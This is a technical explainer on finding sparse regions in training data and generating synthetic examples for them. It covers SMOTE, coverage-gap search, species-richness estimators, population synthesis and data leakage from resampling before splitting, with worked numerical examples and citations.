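# Generating synthetic training examples for sparse regions of feature space, and the risk of harmful outliers

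## Sparse regions in training data and the idea of generating examples for them

Most datasets have sparse regions, meaning kinds of input with few or no examples, and machine-learning models tend to do badly on them. A practitioner who cannot collect more real examples of these inputs can generate synthetic ones and add them to the training set. People have tried this with fraud records, medical images and travel surveys, among other data. It can help, but it can also do harm, because the model may learn from synthetic examples that describe something that never happens or carry the wrong label.

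*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. The biased training set drawn from them contained black dogs and non-black cats, while the test pictures showed both animals in every colour. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) had already described this kind of bias and explained how it causes errors. Nose shape and whiskers help to tell a cat from a dog, but coat colour alone separates them perfectly in such a training set, so training can produce a model that uses only colour. That model makes no mistakes on its training pictures, but it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The biased model in the 2018 experiment made the same kind of error, labelling some black cats as dogs.

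You can't detect this from the training score. Setting aside a random tenth of the biased pictures for validation would not help either, because that tenth would contain almost no black cats.

### Feature space, density and shift

In feature space, each example is a point and each measured property is a coordinate. The coordinates might be pixel values for a photograph, or age, household size and number of cars for a person in a survey. The density at a location is the number of examples near it per unit of volume. A sparse region is a part of the space that holds few or no training examples even though real inputs can fall there, such as the region containing black cats in the pet data.

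What counts as "real inputs" depends on where the model will work. The target distribution is the distribution of inputs that it will meet in use, and this often differs from the distribution that produced the training set. The mildest form of difference is covariate shift, which Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write as

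$$P_T(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X), \qquad P_T(X) \neq P(X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label, $P$ the training distribution and $P_T$ the target. The relation of input to label stays put and only the frequency of the inputs changes. The pet data fit this description: a picture of a black cat is a picture of a cat in both distributions, but one of them hardly ever yields such a picture.

Chung and colleagues measure the resulting damage by the generalisation error, which they define as a gap between two averages:

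$$G = \int L(f(x), y)\, p(x, y)\, dx\, dy \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is, and $p(x,y)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ with label $y$ in use. The integral is the average loss on the target distribution, and the sum is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Suppose a model labels every black pet a dog and every other pet a cat, and that $L$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that cats and dogs are equally common in use, and that half of each are black. The training loss is 0, but in use the model gets every black cat and every non-black dog wrong. These are half of all the animals, so $G = 0.5$.

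Many textbooks use "generalisation error" to mean the integral alone. By the formula above, however, a model that errs on 40% of its training examples and 40% of inputs in use has $G = 0$, even though it is a poor model.

### How a respectable test score can hide the gap

The pet data are contrived, but Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, found the same pattern in COMPAS, a set of records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica published. They trained a decision tree to predict re-offending from sex, age, race and marital status. The data included only 100 Hispanic women, so they kept 20 for testing and varied how many of the other 80 they used for training. When they used none, accuracy for this group was below 50%, and it rose as they added more. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout.

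With a test group of twenty, one changed prediction moves accuracy by five points, so the exact shape of the climb deserves little weight. The flat overall accuracy is a more reliable finding, and an analyst who watched only that number could not have noticed the gap opening or closing. The improvement also came from real records. Synthetic records would have to imitate the missing women well enough to produce the same improvement, without real examples of them to copy.

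An out-of-distribution test, which draws its data from a different distribution than the training set, is the usual way to look for such failures. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark for programs that recover the equation of a surface from sample points. In its version of the test, a program fits its equation on inputs between −5 and 5 along each axis and is then evaluated only on inputs from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10. Methods that predict well inside the fitted range (interpolation) often do much worse outside it (extrapolation).

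Ordinary random splits mostly test interpolation. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026), 46.0% to 99.6% of the test points in a random split, depending on the dataset, lay inside the convex hull of the training points (the smallest region without dents that encloses them all). These figures were calculated after a projection that keeps 99% of the variance, and they depend heavily on the choice of coordinates. On the Naval dataset, the share dropped to 1.3% with all 14 features. To force extrapolation, the experimenters held out roughly the top tenth of one feature at a time, and every method that relied on a single model then scored worse on all eight datasets.

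A test labeled "out-of-distribution" does not necessarily reach a sparse region. In materials science, researchers often leave a chemical element or structural group out of training and test on it. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports that even simple models based on decision trees pass most such tests, and that the materials in the tests they pass lie mostly within the region of feature space that the training data already cover.

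### Why a region is empty

A gap in the training data may exist because inputs of that kind are rare, because the sampling missed them, or because they are impossible. It helps to know which before generating examples to fill it.

Population synthesis, a branch of transport research that builds artificial populations for travel simulations, has clear terms for gaps in data. In *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019) work with three nested sets: all conceivable combinations of attributes, the combinations that occur in the population, and the combinations that occur in the sample. A sampling zero is a combination that exists in the population but not in the sample, while a structural zero is conceivable but does not exist in the population. They also note that gaps are so common because the amount of data needed to fill the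 space evenly grows exponentially with the number of features.

Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, supply figures for all three sets, using a travel survey of 162,588 people in Montreal as a stand-in for the whole population. Seven attributes describe each person, and multiplying out their categories gives 27,720 conceivable combinations. The survey contains 4,282 of them. A random 1% sample contains 628. So the sample leaves 27,092 combinations empty, and only 3,654 of those, about 13%, turn up in the full survey. Anyone who filled empty combinations at random would mostly be inventing people who do not appear there. (Some would exist all the same, since the survey itself reached only about 4% of the region's inhabitants.)

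Gaps left by sampling are the only ones that are clearly worth filling. The inputs exist, the model will receive them, and they are missing only because of how somebody gathered the data. Chung and colleagues call missing examples "benign" if they are absent by chance, in which case more data from the same source will supply them. They call them "malignant" if the collection process favours other inputs, so that collecting more data the same way will not fill the gap. Their examples of the second kind include homeless people and undocumented immigrants, whom a census struggles to reach. The Montreal gaps are benign by this definition, since the 1% sample was random, but they still contain more than a fifth of the people, because the 628 observed combinations account for only 78.2%.

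The case for generating examples where real inputs are rare depends on how much harm errors there do. Suppose a region receives one input in a thousand, and better training data cut its error rate from 40% to 20%. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.02 percentage points. But if a mistake in that region does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the improvement is worth as much as a ten-point rise in ordinary accuracy. Weiss (2012), in *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning*, gives equipment failure and medical diagnosis as examples: a false alarm leads to an unnecessary replacement or a follow-up test, while a miss can cut off a service or kill a patient. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally. In the mammography data that Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) used in *SMOTE*, 260 of 11,183 samples are calcifications, a possible sign of cancer, so a program that labelled every sample "normal"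 would be right 97.68% of the time.

Weiss distinguishes relative rarity, a small share of the data, from absolute rarity, a small number of examples. A dataset with 10,000 positive examples among a million negatives has the same proportions as one with 10 among a thousand, but the larger set may cover the rare class quite well. Absolute rarity is the more natural reason to generate examples. It can also occur within a common class. For example, a dataset with plenty of patients in the broad class "sick" may have almost none with botulism.

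Impossible inputs need no training examples. The standard illustration is a child with a driving licence. Any label attached to such a point is meaningless, and the model gains nothing from getting it right. But Garrido and colleagues point out that "impossible" sometimes means only "very unlikely", and that a rule such as zero income for everyone under 15 is a modelling convenience. Asudeh and colleagues have a human expert rule out combinations, but in their own demonstration they excluded everyone under 20 who was not single, although people can be married at nineteen.

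The three cases can look identical in the data. Nothing in an empty cell shows why it is empty, so the decision to fill it always depends on outside information, whether an expert's rule, knowledge of how the data were collected, or a second data source.

### The simplest generator

The standard method for making new points is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla and colleagues first published in 2002. They had noticed a problem with the obvious remedy of copying rare examples. Given many copies of the same few points, a decision tree draws a tight box around each one and learns little about the space between. SMOTE puts new points into that space. It takes a real example $x_i$ of the rare class (the seed), finds its nearest neighbours of the same class, five in the original implementation, picks one of them, $x_j$, and computes

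$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random. The new point receives the rare-class label.

For the seed (2, 10), the neighbour (3, 14) and $\lambda = 0.25$, the difference between the two points is (1, 4), and adding a quarter of it to the seed gives (2.25, 11). With $\lambda = 0$ the result is the seed and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the neighbour, so every new point lies on the line between them. The published pseudo-code differs slightly from the published description because it draws a new random number for each coordinate. Draws of 0.25 and 0.75 would give (2.25, 13), which is off the line but inside the rectangle with the two real points at opposite corners.

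### Near points and far points

Interpolated points are fairly safe because real examples of the same class lie on either side, but for the same reason they often add little. If coat colour were one coordinate of the pet data, interpolating between a white cat and a brown one would give a light brown cat, and no choice of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 would give a cat darker than the darkest in the training set. $\lambda$ can also be set above 1. In the numerical example, $\lambda = 2$ gives (4, 18), well past the neighbour, but nobody has observed what is true there. The point may belong to another class, or no real input may ever land there.

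A model could learn more from synthetic points farther from the real data, but those points are also more likely to be false. Distance is only a rough guide to this risk. Chawla and colleagues applied SMOTE to a simulation of a can being crushed and warned that it could create synthetic neighbours beneath the can's surface, where the interesting label did not apply.

Generators that learn the whole distribution also have a measurable trade-off between covering missing cases and producing feasible ones. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022) compares two kinds of neural network, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. The variational autoencoder reproduced 23.5% of the population that the sample had missed, and 79.2% of its output was feasible, compared with 18.3% and 89.0% for the generative adversarial network.

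In the Montreal study, between 90% and 94% of the generated people had combinations that occur in the survey, but the rest accounted for thousands of distinct combinations that do not. The generator that recovered the most missing combinations found about 2,580 of the 3,654, and it also produced about 3,235 that appear nowhere in the survey. A more cautious variant found about 2,470 and produced about 2,400 unattested ones. The first generator therefore recovered about 110 more real combinations than the second, but also produced about 830 more doubtful ones. Both variants beat the plain version of the same network on recovery and feasibility, but choosing among the better generators still meant trading one for the other.

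In 2018, Chung and colleagues chose conservative generators to avoid "adding bad examples and outliers that can harm the model's generalization performance". Yet on one of their datasets, about the fuel consumption of cars, the generator that could produce values beyond those observed did better than SMOTE.

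## Finding the sparse regions and estimating what is missing

When every attribute has only a few categories, as with sex, race and marital status, an analyst can find the sparse regions by counting records. Asudeh and colleagues call any choice of values for some or all of the attributes a pattern, so "Hispanic" is a pattern and "widowed and Hispanic" is a narrower one. The coverage of a pattern is the number of records that match it. A pattern is a gap if its coverage is below a threshold set by the analyst. A common threshold is about 30, but this is only a rule of thumb.

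The COMPAS analysis used four attributes with 2, 4, 4 and 7 values. That makes 224 full combinations for 6,889 people, or about 31 people each if they were spread evenly, but they weren't. With a threshold of only 10 people, every individual value had enough examples, but the method reported 65 gaps among the combinations, 19 of them involving just two attributes. It reports only the most general gaps, since a dataset with too few widowed Hispanics must also have too few widowed Hispanic women. The dataset had two widowed Hispanics, both with several offences, and a model has no other examples of that group to learn from.

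The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, patterns, because each attribute can take one of its values or stay open. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always list the most general gaps in polynomial time, but their DeepDiver search avoids most of the work in practice. It starts with every attribute open and fixes one after another until the number of matching examples drops below the threshold. Then it reopens attributes for as long as the number stays below the threshold. The pattern where it stops is a most general gap. The search can then skip all narrower patterns, which are also gaps, and all broader ones, which are not.

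A fast search doesn't solve the problem of having too few listings per combination. On 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 yes-or-no attributes and a threshold of 50, there were several thousand gaps, most of which combined five or six attributes. Five such attributes make 32 combinations, so even a perfectly balanced dataset of 1,000 listings would have only about 31 per combination, which is below the threshold. Checking only combinations of one or two attributes is practical, and took DeepDiver about ten seconds for 35 attributes, but it misses gaps that take three attributes to describe. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the same two reasons, exponential growth and too few samples per group, for not treating every intersection of groups as a separate group.

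Photographs usually come without labels for race or sex, so the members of each group can't be counted directly. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) uses crowd workers to check whether a group reaches the threshold, aiming for as few tasks as possible. *Chameleon* (2024) uses large pretrained models to fill such gaps, choosing combinations of attributes so that a small number of new examples closes all of them.

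An analyst who has a sample of inputs from actual use can measure what is missing more directly. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) lists the combinations of $t$ attribute values that occur in use and calculates the share that never occur in the training data, from 0 (none missing) to 1 (all missing). This measure can't flag an impossible combination, because it only includes combinations that have occurred in use.

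### Distance and density

Counting requires dividing continuous features into bins, and a bin edge can make a 35-year-old "young" and a 36-year-old "old". Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, avoid bins. They rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and treat a location as covered if at least $k$ training examples lie within a distance $\rho$ of it, or equivalently, if its $k$-th nearest neighbour is no farther away than $\rho$.

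For $k$ they again suggest about 30. One of their suggestions for $\rho$ is to take the volume that would hold $k$ examples if the data were uniform, enlarge it by a factor $c$ such as 2, and use the radius of a ball with that volume:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\frac{c\,k\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}{n}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of features and $\Gamma$ the function that extends factorials to fractions. For 10,000 examples this gives a radius of 0.044 with two features, 0.55 with ten and 0.93 with twenty. With twenty features, then, two examples could sit at nearly opposite ends of one feature's range and still count as neighbours. A ball that large also sticks out of the space that the data occupy, so it catches fewer examples than the formula assumes.

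*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) avoids choosing $\rho$ by comparing a location's $k$-th-neighbour distance with that of each training example. The location is an outlier if its distance is larger than all of theirs. This sets the scale automatically, but it doesn't make near and far points easier to tell apart when there are many features, because random differences in the other features can hide a large difference in one that matters.

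A kernel density estimate replaces the hard radius with a smooth bump around each example:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. Sparse regions are the places where $\hat p(x)$ is low. If $h$ is too small, every space between two examples looks like a gap, and if it is too large, bumps from crowded areas spill into the real gaps and hide them. More features make this much worse. For smooth densities, the squared error at the best width shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. Cutting it tenfold therefore takes about 18 times as much data with one feature and a million times as much with twenty. The estimate is also least reliable, relative to its size, in the sparse regions themselves, where only a few bumps contribute.

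These measures cover only a few features at a time, and somebody has to choose which. They also don't show whether a gap does any harm. In 2021, Asudeh and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a point in a picture lay on a cat or on the background, after deleting the training points from a patch around one ear. The classifiers drew the cat's outline straight across the patch and cut the ear off. They missed fewer than 5% of the cat's points overall, but 54% of those in the patch. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of this literature, describes the same experiment with a patch far from the outline, where performance differed from the overall figure by only about 4%. The gap around the ear did more harm because the classifiers couldn't infer the ear from the surrounding points.

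### Estimating the missing examples from overlapping sources

Chung and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 that estimates *how many* examples are missing. It needs no test data, but it does need training data from several overlapping sources, with the duplicates still in. Suppose that many crowd workers each list some professional basketball players. The stars appear on many lists, while others appear on one or none. If a large share of the names appear only once, there are probably many more that nobody has listed. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces this reasoning back through counts of butterflies and the wartime code-breaking of Good and Turing.

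The procedure has four steps, which a classification task repeats for each class:

1. Choose the feature that correlates most strongly with the label. The estimator handles one feature at a time, and the counts can change with the choice.
2. Sort the records by that feature and cut them into buckets. Each bucket takes in records until its estimated coverage reaches a threshold (0.5 in their example), and then the next one starts.
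3. Estimate the coverage of each bucket as $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records in it and $f_1$ the number of items that occur exactly once.
4. Estimate the total number of distinct items with a formula called Chao92, and subtract the number already seen.

The result is either a weight for the existing examples in the bucket or the number of synthetic examples to generate there.

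The bucketing rule also needs a minimum bucket size. Without one, it would close a bucket that contained only two copies of the same record, because such a bucket has no singletons and a coverage of 1. This can happen because copies share a feature value and so can be adjacent in the sorted list. Chung and colleagues report that equal-sized buckets with a minimum coverage work well.

The Chao92 formula is

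$$\hat D = \frac{c}{\hat C} + \frac{f_1\,\hat\gamma^2}{\hat C}, \qquad \hat\gamma^2 = \max\left\{\frac{c}{\hat C}\cdot\frac{\sum_i i(i-1)f_i}{n(n-1)} - 1,\; 0\right\},$$

where $c$ is the number of distinct items seen and $f_i$ the number seen exactly $i$ times. The first term scales up the observed count by the coverage. That alone would be enough if every item were equally likely to turn up. When some are much likelier than others, the common ones crowd the sample and the first term comes out too low, so the second term adds a correction based on $\hat\gamma^2$, a measure of the unevenness.

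Take a bucket of 200 records with 120 distinct items, of which 70 occur once, 30 twice, 10 three times and 10 four times. The coverage is $1 - 70/200 = 0.65$, and the first term is $120/0.65 \approx 184.6$. The sum in the second formula is $2\cdot30 + 6\cdot10 + 12\cdot10 = 240$, so

$$\hat\gamma^2 \approx 184.6 \cdot \frac{240}{200 \cdot 199} - 1 \approx 0.113, \qquad \hat D \approx 184.6 + \frac{70 \cdot 0.113}{0.65} \approx 197.$$

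About 77 of 197 items, or 39%, are missing. The coverage of 0.65 is the share of probability that belongs to the items already seen. The remaining 35% is the missing mass, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) defines as the probability that the next draw is something new. The missing mass is a little lower than the share of items missing because unseen items tend to be rarer.

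The 77 is a rough figure. An older formula, Chao84, gives $c + f_1^2/(2f_2) \approx 202$ distinct items for the same bucket. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) describes that formula as a lower bound, yet here it lies above the Chao92 estimate. Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, quote a worst-case guarantee for the missing mass $M_0$, which holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

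$$M_0 \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\epsilon)}{n}}.$$

At 99% confidence and 200 records, the right-hand side is $0.35 + 0.77 = 1.12$. No probability exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no information. Shrinking the margin from 0.77 to 0.1 would take about 12,000 records in the bucket.

Smaller buckets locate the gaps more precisely but tend to make them look larger than they are. Suppose the bucket splits into halves of 100 records and 60 distinct items each, with 45 singletons in one half and 25 in the other. Without the skew correction, the estimates for the halves are 109 and 80, which add up to 189, compared with 185 for the whole bucket. The 2015 paper shows that, for an even split of equally likely items, any imbalance in the singletons raises the total estimate.

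### When the estimate goes wrong

The calculation treats the sources as independent. If a second source copied the first, so that every record in the worked bucket appeared twice as often, there would be no singletons, the coverage would be 1 and the estimate of missing items would fall from 77 to 0. One dominant source causes the opposite error. If one worker lists all fifty US states and nobody else answers, there are fifty singletons, the coverage is 0 and the estimate is infinite, although nothing is missing. Chung and colleagues encountered a milder form of this error in 2015, when they asked crowd workers for the economic output of US states and a few workers supplied far more answers than the rest.

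The method also needs data in which the same item can appear more than once. Players, companies and films can recur across sources, but independently taken photographs almost never do, and a set without repeats again has an estimated coverage of 0. For the pet pictures, Chung and colleagues created the overlap by sampling repeatedly from one collection.

The method can produce the wrong examples even when its count is correct, because it assumes that the missing items resemble the rare ones in the same bucket. Suppose the people who appear only once in a survey are young renters who seldom answer, and the people who never appear are old and have no telephone. The method would then add more young renters. Chung and colleagues don't expect it to help when a model needs extreme outliers or the long tail of the missing distribution.

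Using only one feature is most limiting when the gap lies along another. If the buckets are based on education but the missing people are night workers at every level of education, each bucket gets a similar estimate and none stands out. In images, a single feature is one pixel or something close to it. Chung and colleagues leave the extension to several features for future work. The choice of feature also depends on correlations in the biased data, which may not hold in deployment.

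The most serious limit is that the formula cannot account for groups absent from every source. If the population behind the worked bucket included another thousand people whom no source can reach, the 200 records would be the same, so $f_1$ would still be 70 and the answer would still be 77. The formula estimates what more sampling from the same sources would find, and covariate shift often arises because those sources sample the wrong places. The estimate is also less accurate when much is missing. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same estimators to software testing, cites a finding that their accuracy depends strongly on how evenly the species occur and how complete the sample already is.

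### Telling missed regions from impossible ones

Species estimates extrapolate from real records, so they don't count impossible items. The other methods, except the comparison with inputs from use, flag both regions that the data missed and regions that are impossible. Most deep generative models also have no explicit way to tell the two apart, according to *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025).

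Domain rules can exclude some combinations that are missing because they are impossible. In the 2018 system of Asudeh and colleagues, each expert rule lists values that cannot occur together, such as "male" and "pregnant", and the program checks the rules while it searches for combinations to collect. With two rules in place, it proposed five profiles for COMPAS that together would cover the two-attribute gaps, including widowed Hispanics aged 20 to 40.

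In the Montreal survey, a simple rule can identify many impossible combinations. In the categories that Abbasi and colleagues list, the youngest age group and the small-children categories for employment and mobility each hold 3.63% of people, so they are evidently the same children. A rule that these three categories only occur together cuts the conceivable combinations from 27,720 to 14,520. Of the combinations missing from the 1% sample, the share that occur in the full survey then doubles from 13% to 26%. The other 74% satisfy the rule but still don't appear in the full survey.

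Outside population figures help with some of those. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) takes a population estimate for each Mexican municipality from mobile-phone data and divides it by the 2020 census count. A ratio below 1 means the phone data miss people, though the ratio can exceed 1 because some people have several devices. The same comparison works for any group with a known size. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about ten of its members, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in 20,000, so an empty cell points to a fault in the collection. For a group that makes up one person in 5,000, the chance of drawing none is 82%, so an empty cell is almost no evidence of such a fault.

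Such figures usually come as totals for one or two attributes. Separate totals for marital status and age can show that a region has widowed people and people aged 20 to 24, but not whether it has widowed people of that age. A census can also miss the same people as the training data, in which case comparing the two does not reveal the gap.

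## Deciding whether to generate at all

Finding a harmful gap doesn't show that synthetic examples can fill it. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, write down what has to be true for them to help:

$$L_T(\theta_{\text{aug}}) < L_T(\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the model trained on the real data alone, $\theta_{\text{aug}}$ is the model trained on both the real and synthetic data, and $L_T$ is the average loss on the target distribution. Much of the evidence people offer for synthetic data doesn't show whether this condition holds. The examples can look realistic, the classes can be perfectly balanced, and the score on held-out training data can rise without any improvement on the target distribution.

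Kulynych and colleagues argue that a gain under shift needs information about the target distribution that the training set lacks. An own-data generator (they call its use "bootstrapped augmentation") has no such information. It works from the training set $S$ and some random numbers, so anyone who already has $S$ learns nothing more about the world from its output $\tilde S$. For any fact $F$ about the target distribution,

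$$I(F;\, S, \tilde S) = I(F;\, S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This holds for SMOTE and for the largest neural network alike, as long as the network has seen only $S$. If it has seen only black dogs and non-black cats, it will mostly make more of them, and it may even exaggerate the bias.

An external generator can do better because it draws on outside information, such as another hospital's records, an expert's causal model, or an image model pretrained on many pictures of black cats. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of image generators that ignore parts of their prompts, partly because pictures from the web come with short and sloppy captions. Developers tuned a second model on carefully described pictures, which supplied the extra information, and used it to write detailed captions for the training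 pictures. Image generators trained on those captions followed prompts much better. But an outside source helps only if it covers what is missing. Records from a second hospital with the same mix of patients would not teach a model about a group that neither hospital treats.

The two kinds of generator overlap a little, because even a simple rule contains an assumption. SMOTE assumes that whatever lies between two neighbouring fraud cases is also fraud. Where that is true, the analyst has added information that the model might not have learned from the data.

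### Why an own-data generator can still help

The equation above limits information, not performance. Learning algorithms don't make perfect use of their data, and extra examples can change how they use it. Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$, and the generator copies each example many times, keeping the label and adding random noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every coordinate. The average squared error over the copies is

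$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The second term is a penalty on large coefficients, the same one used in ridge regression. This penalty is a form of regularisation. It makes the model less likely to fit accidents of a small sample, which can lower the error on new data. The noisy copies may therefore help even though they contain no new information, but the analyst could also have added the penalty directly, without generating any data.

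Kulynych and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which generative models trained on the dataset they were augmenting did about as well as SMOTE or copying existing examples, or at most modestly better. They conclude that regularisation can help on inputs like those in the training set but cannot systematically correct a distribution shift. Claims that such generators make a dataset "more representative" are therefore probably overstated.

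### The circular problem

Checking whether the condition holds means testing both models on labelled examples from the target distribution, but people usually turn to synthetic data because they have few or no such examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. They describe a hospital that adds synthetic patients to its training data and sees its internal test scores improve. The hospital cannot know whether the improvement will hold at another hospital with different patients, where it could even reverse. The same problem affects every other remedy for unrepresentative data.

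Testing a classifier takes fewer examples than training one, perhaps hundreds instead of thousands. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on one target input in ten. With $m$ test examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/m}$. With 300 examples, that is 1.8 percentage points, so a five-point gain would stand out. With 20 examples, it is 7 points, and a five-point gain could easily be luck. With no target examples, the analyst can only decide based on what they believe about the generator's source.

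This suggests an order of work:

1. Set aside some labelled target examples before doing anything else. Do not use them as seeds or to choose settings.
2. Split the remaining real data, and fit the generator to the training part only.
3. Train the best available model on real data alone, then with each of the cheaper remedies described below.
4. Choose the measure of success in advance, generate, and keep the synthetic examples only if they beat the best of those models on the reserved examples.

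Reserving real examples for evaluation is a problem when the group is tiny, because it leaves fewer seeds for generation. Reserving 20 of 40 examples, for instance, halves the number of seeds. Cross-validation reduces this problem by holding out each part of the data in turn and generating only from the rest, so every example is used for both evaluation and generation, but never in the same round.

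Choosing a generator's settings by looking at the final test results biases the comparison towards whichever method gets the most attempts. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods, and in 35 of them the researchers had chosen their own method's settings or the amount of resampling this way. In one comparison, the researchers could choose from 294 configurations of a new method but only two of plain SMOTE.

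### Generating before splitting

Many people skip the second step. Suppose one example in 25 belongs to the rare class, so balancing the classes takes 23 synthetic examples for each real one. If the analyst generates them before holding out a random fifth of the data for testing, then for each real rare example in the test set, about 18 of the synthetic examples made from it end up in the training set. These lie on lines that start at the test example, so the model has practically been trained on it.

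Generating synthetic examples before splitting the data can greatly inflate published results. Intharah and colleagues report that Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) found more than 20 studies of preterm birth with near-perfect scores for this reason. The scores fell sharply when the data were split first. Intharah and colleagues also searched the medical literature for studies that had tried both orders, and found that generating first had inflated the results in all eight.

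To estimate how common the error of resampling before splitting is, researchers drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110. Of these, 46 describe resampling the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 describe resampling only the training data, and 23 don't specify. After weighting for the growth of this literature over time, the researchers estimate that 37% of applications contain the error (95% interval 25.6% to 48.4%).

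Even after a correct split, resampling the validation data can make a model look better than it is. Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues (2024), in *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?*, tried to predict haemorrhages from prescriptions, with only 3.47% of patients in the rare class. Their neural network did very well on oversampled validation data and badly on the original data. They suspected that it had learned to recognise synthetic rows, since nearly all the "haemorrhage" rows were synthetic. They then trained a second network to tell real rare-class patients from those made by SMOTE. Given one of each, it would have ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Each column recorded whether a patient took a certain drug, as 0 or 1, and interpolating between such rows can produce values like 0.4, which no real row contains. The first network could have used the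 same differences, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

### Cheaper remedies

The most direct alternative is to collect more real examples, which have to come from a source that covers the sparse region. An analyst can estimate how much they would help by training on a quarter, half and then all of the rare examples already available. If the score on the reserved data is still rising when all of them are used, more real data would probably help. The COMPAS experiment with 0 to 80 Hispanic women was a test of this kind.

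For photographs, transformations such as mirroring, cropping or altering the colours are an easy way to make new examples. They also add outside knowledge, since a person knows that a cat remains a cat when its colour changes. Randomly inverting the brightness of the pet pictures, for example, would break the link between dark coats and dogs. Tabular data, such as tax returns, rarely allows similarly simple transformations.

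Class weights make errors on the rare class count for more during training. The usual choice gives both classes the same total weight. In the mammography data, with 260 calcifications and 10,923 other samples, each calcification would get a weight of 42. This has roughly the same effect as training on 42 copies of each one, but it doesn't enlarge the dataset.

The cheapest remedy leaves the training alone and changes only the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the program raises an alarm. Most software uses 0.5 by default, which makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, an alarm is worthwhile when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, or

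$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) gives a clinical example, in which a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a model that ranks its inputs in the wrong order. A pet classifier that looks only at colour gives a black cat the same score as a black dog, so any threshold that accepts black cats also accepts black dogs. Class weights don't help either if the training data has no black cats to weight. Both remedies work best when a class is rare but the model can already recognise it. A region with no examples, such as black cats here, needs outside information, either from real pictures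 or from a source such as a transformation or a pretrained generator.

### The record on tables

Most of the evidence on whether to generate comes from tables with a rare class, and the conclusion depends a lot on how one measures success. The most popular measure in the 71 studies is the G-mean,

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}},$$

where TPR is the share of rare-class examples that the model catches and TNR the share of common-class examples that it correctly leaves alone. A model that never raises an alarm scores 0.

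Resampling raised the G-mean in an ovarian cancer study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They had data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour, which was malignant in about 20% of cases, and fitted logistic regression models to data from four-fifths of the women. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones, for a G-mean of 0.55. They then balanced the training data by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or applying SMOTE. The resulting models correctly classified 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and 74% to 78% of the benign ones, for a G-mean of at least 0.71.

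Lowering the threshold of the original models to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave results in the same range as balancing. Balancing did not make the models better at telling the tumours apart. Their ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant tumour higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

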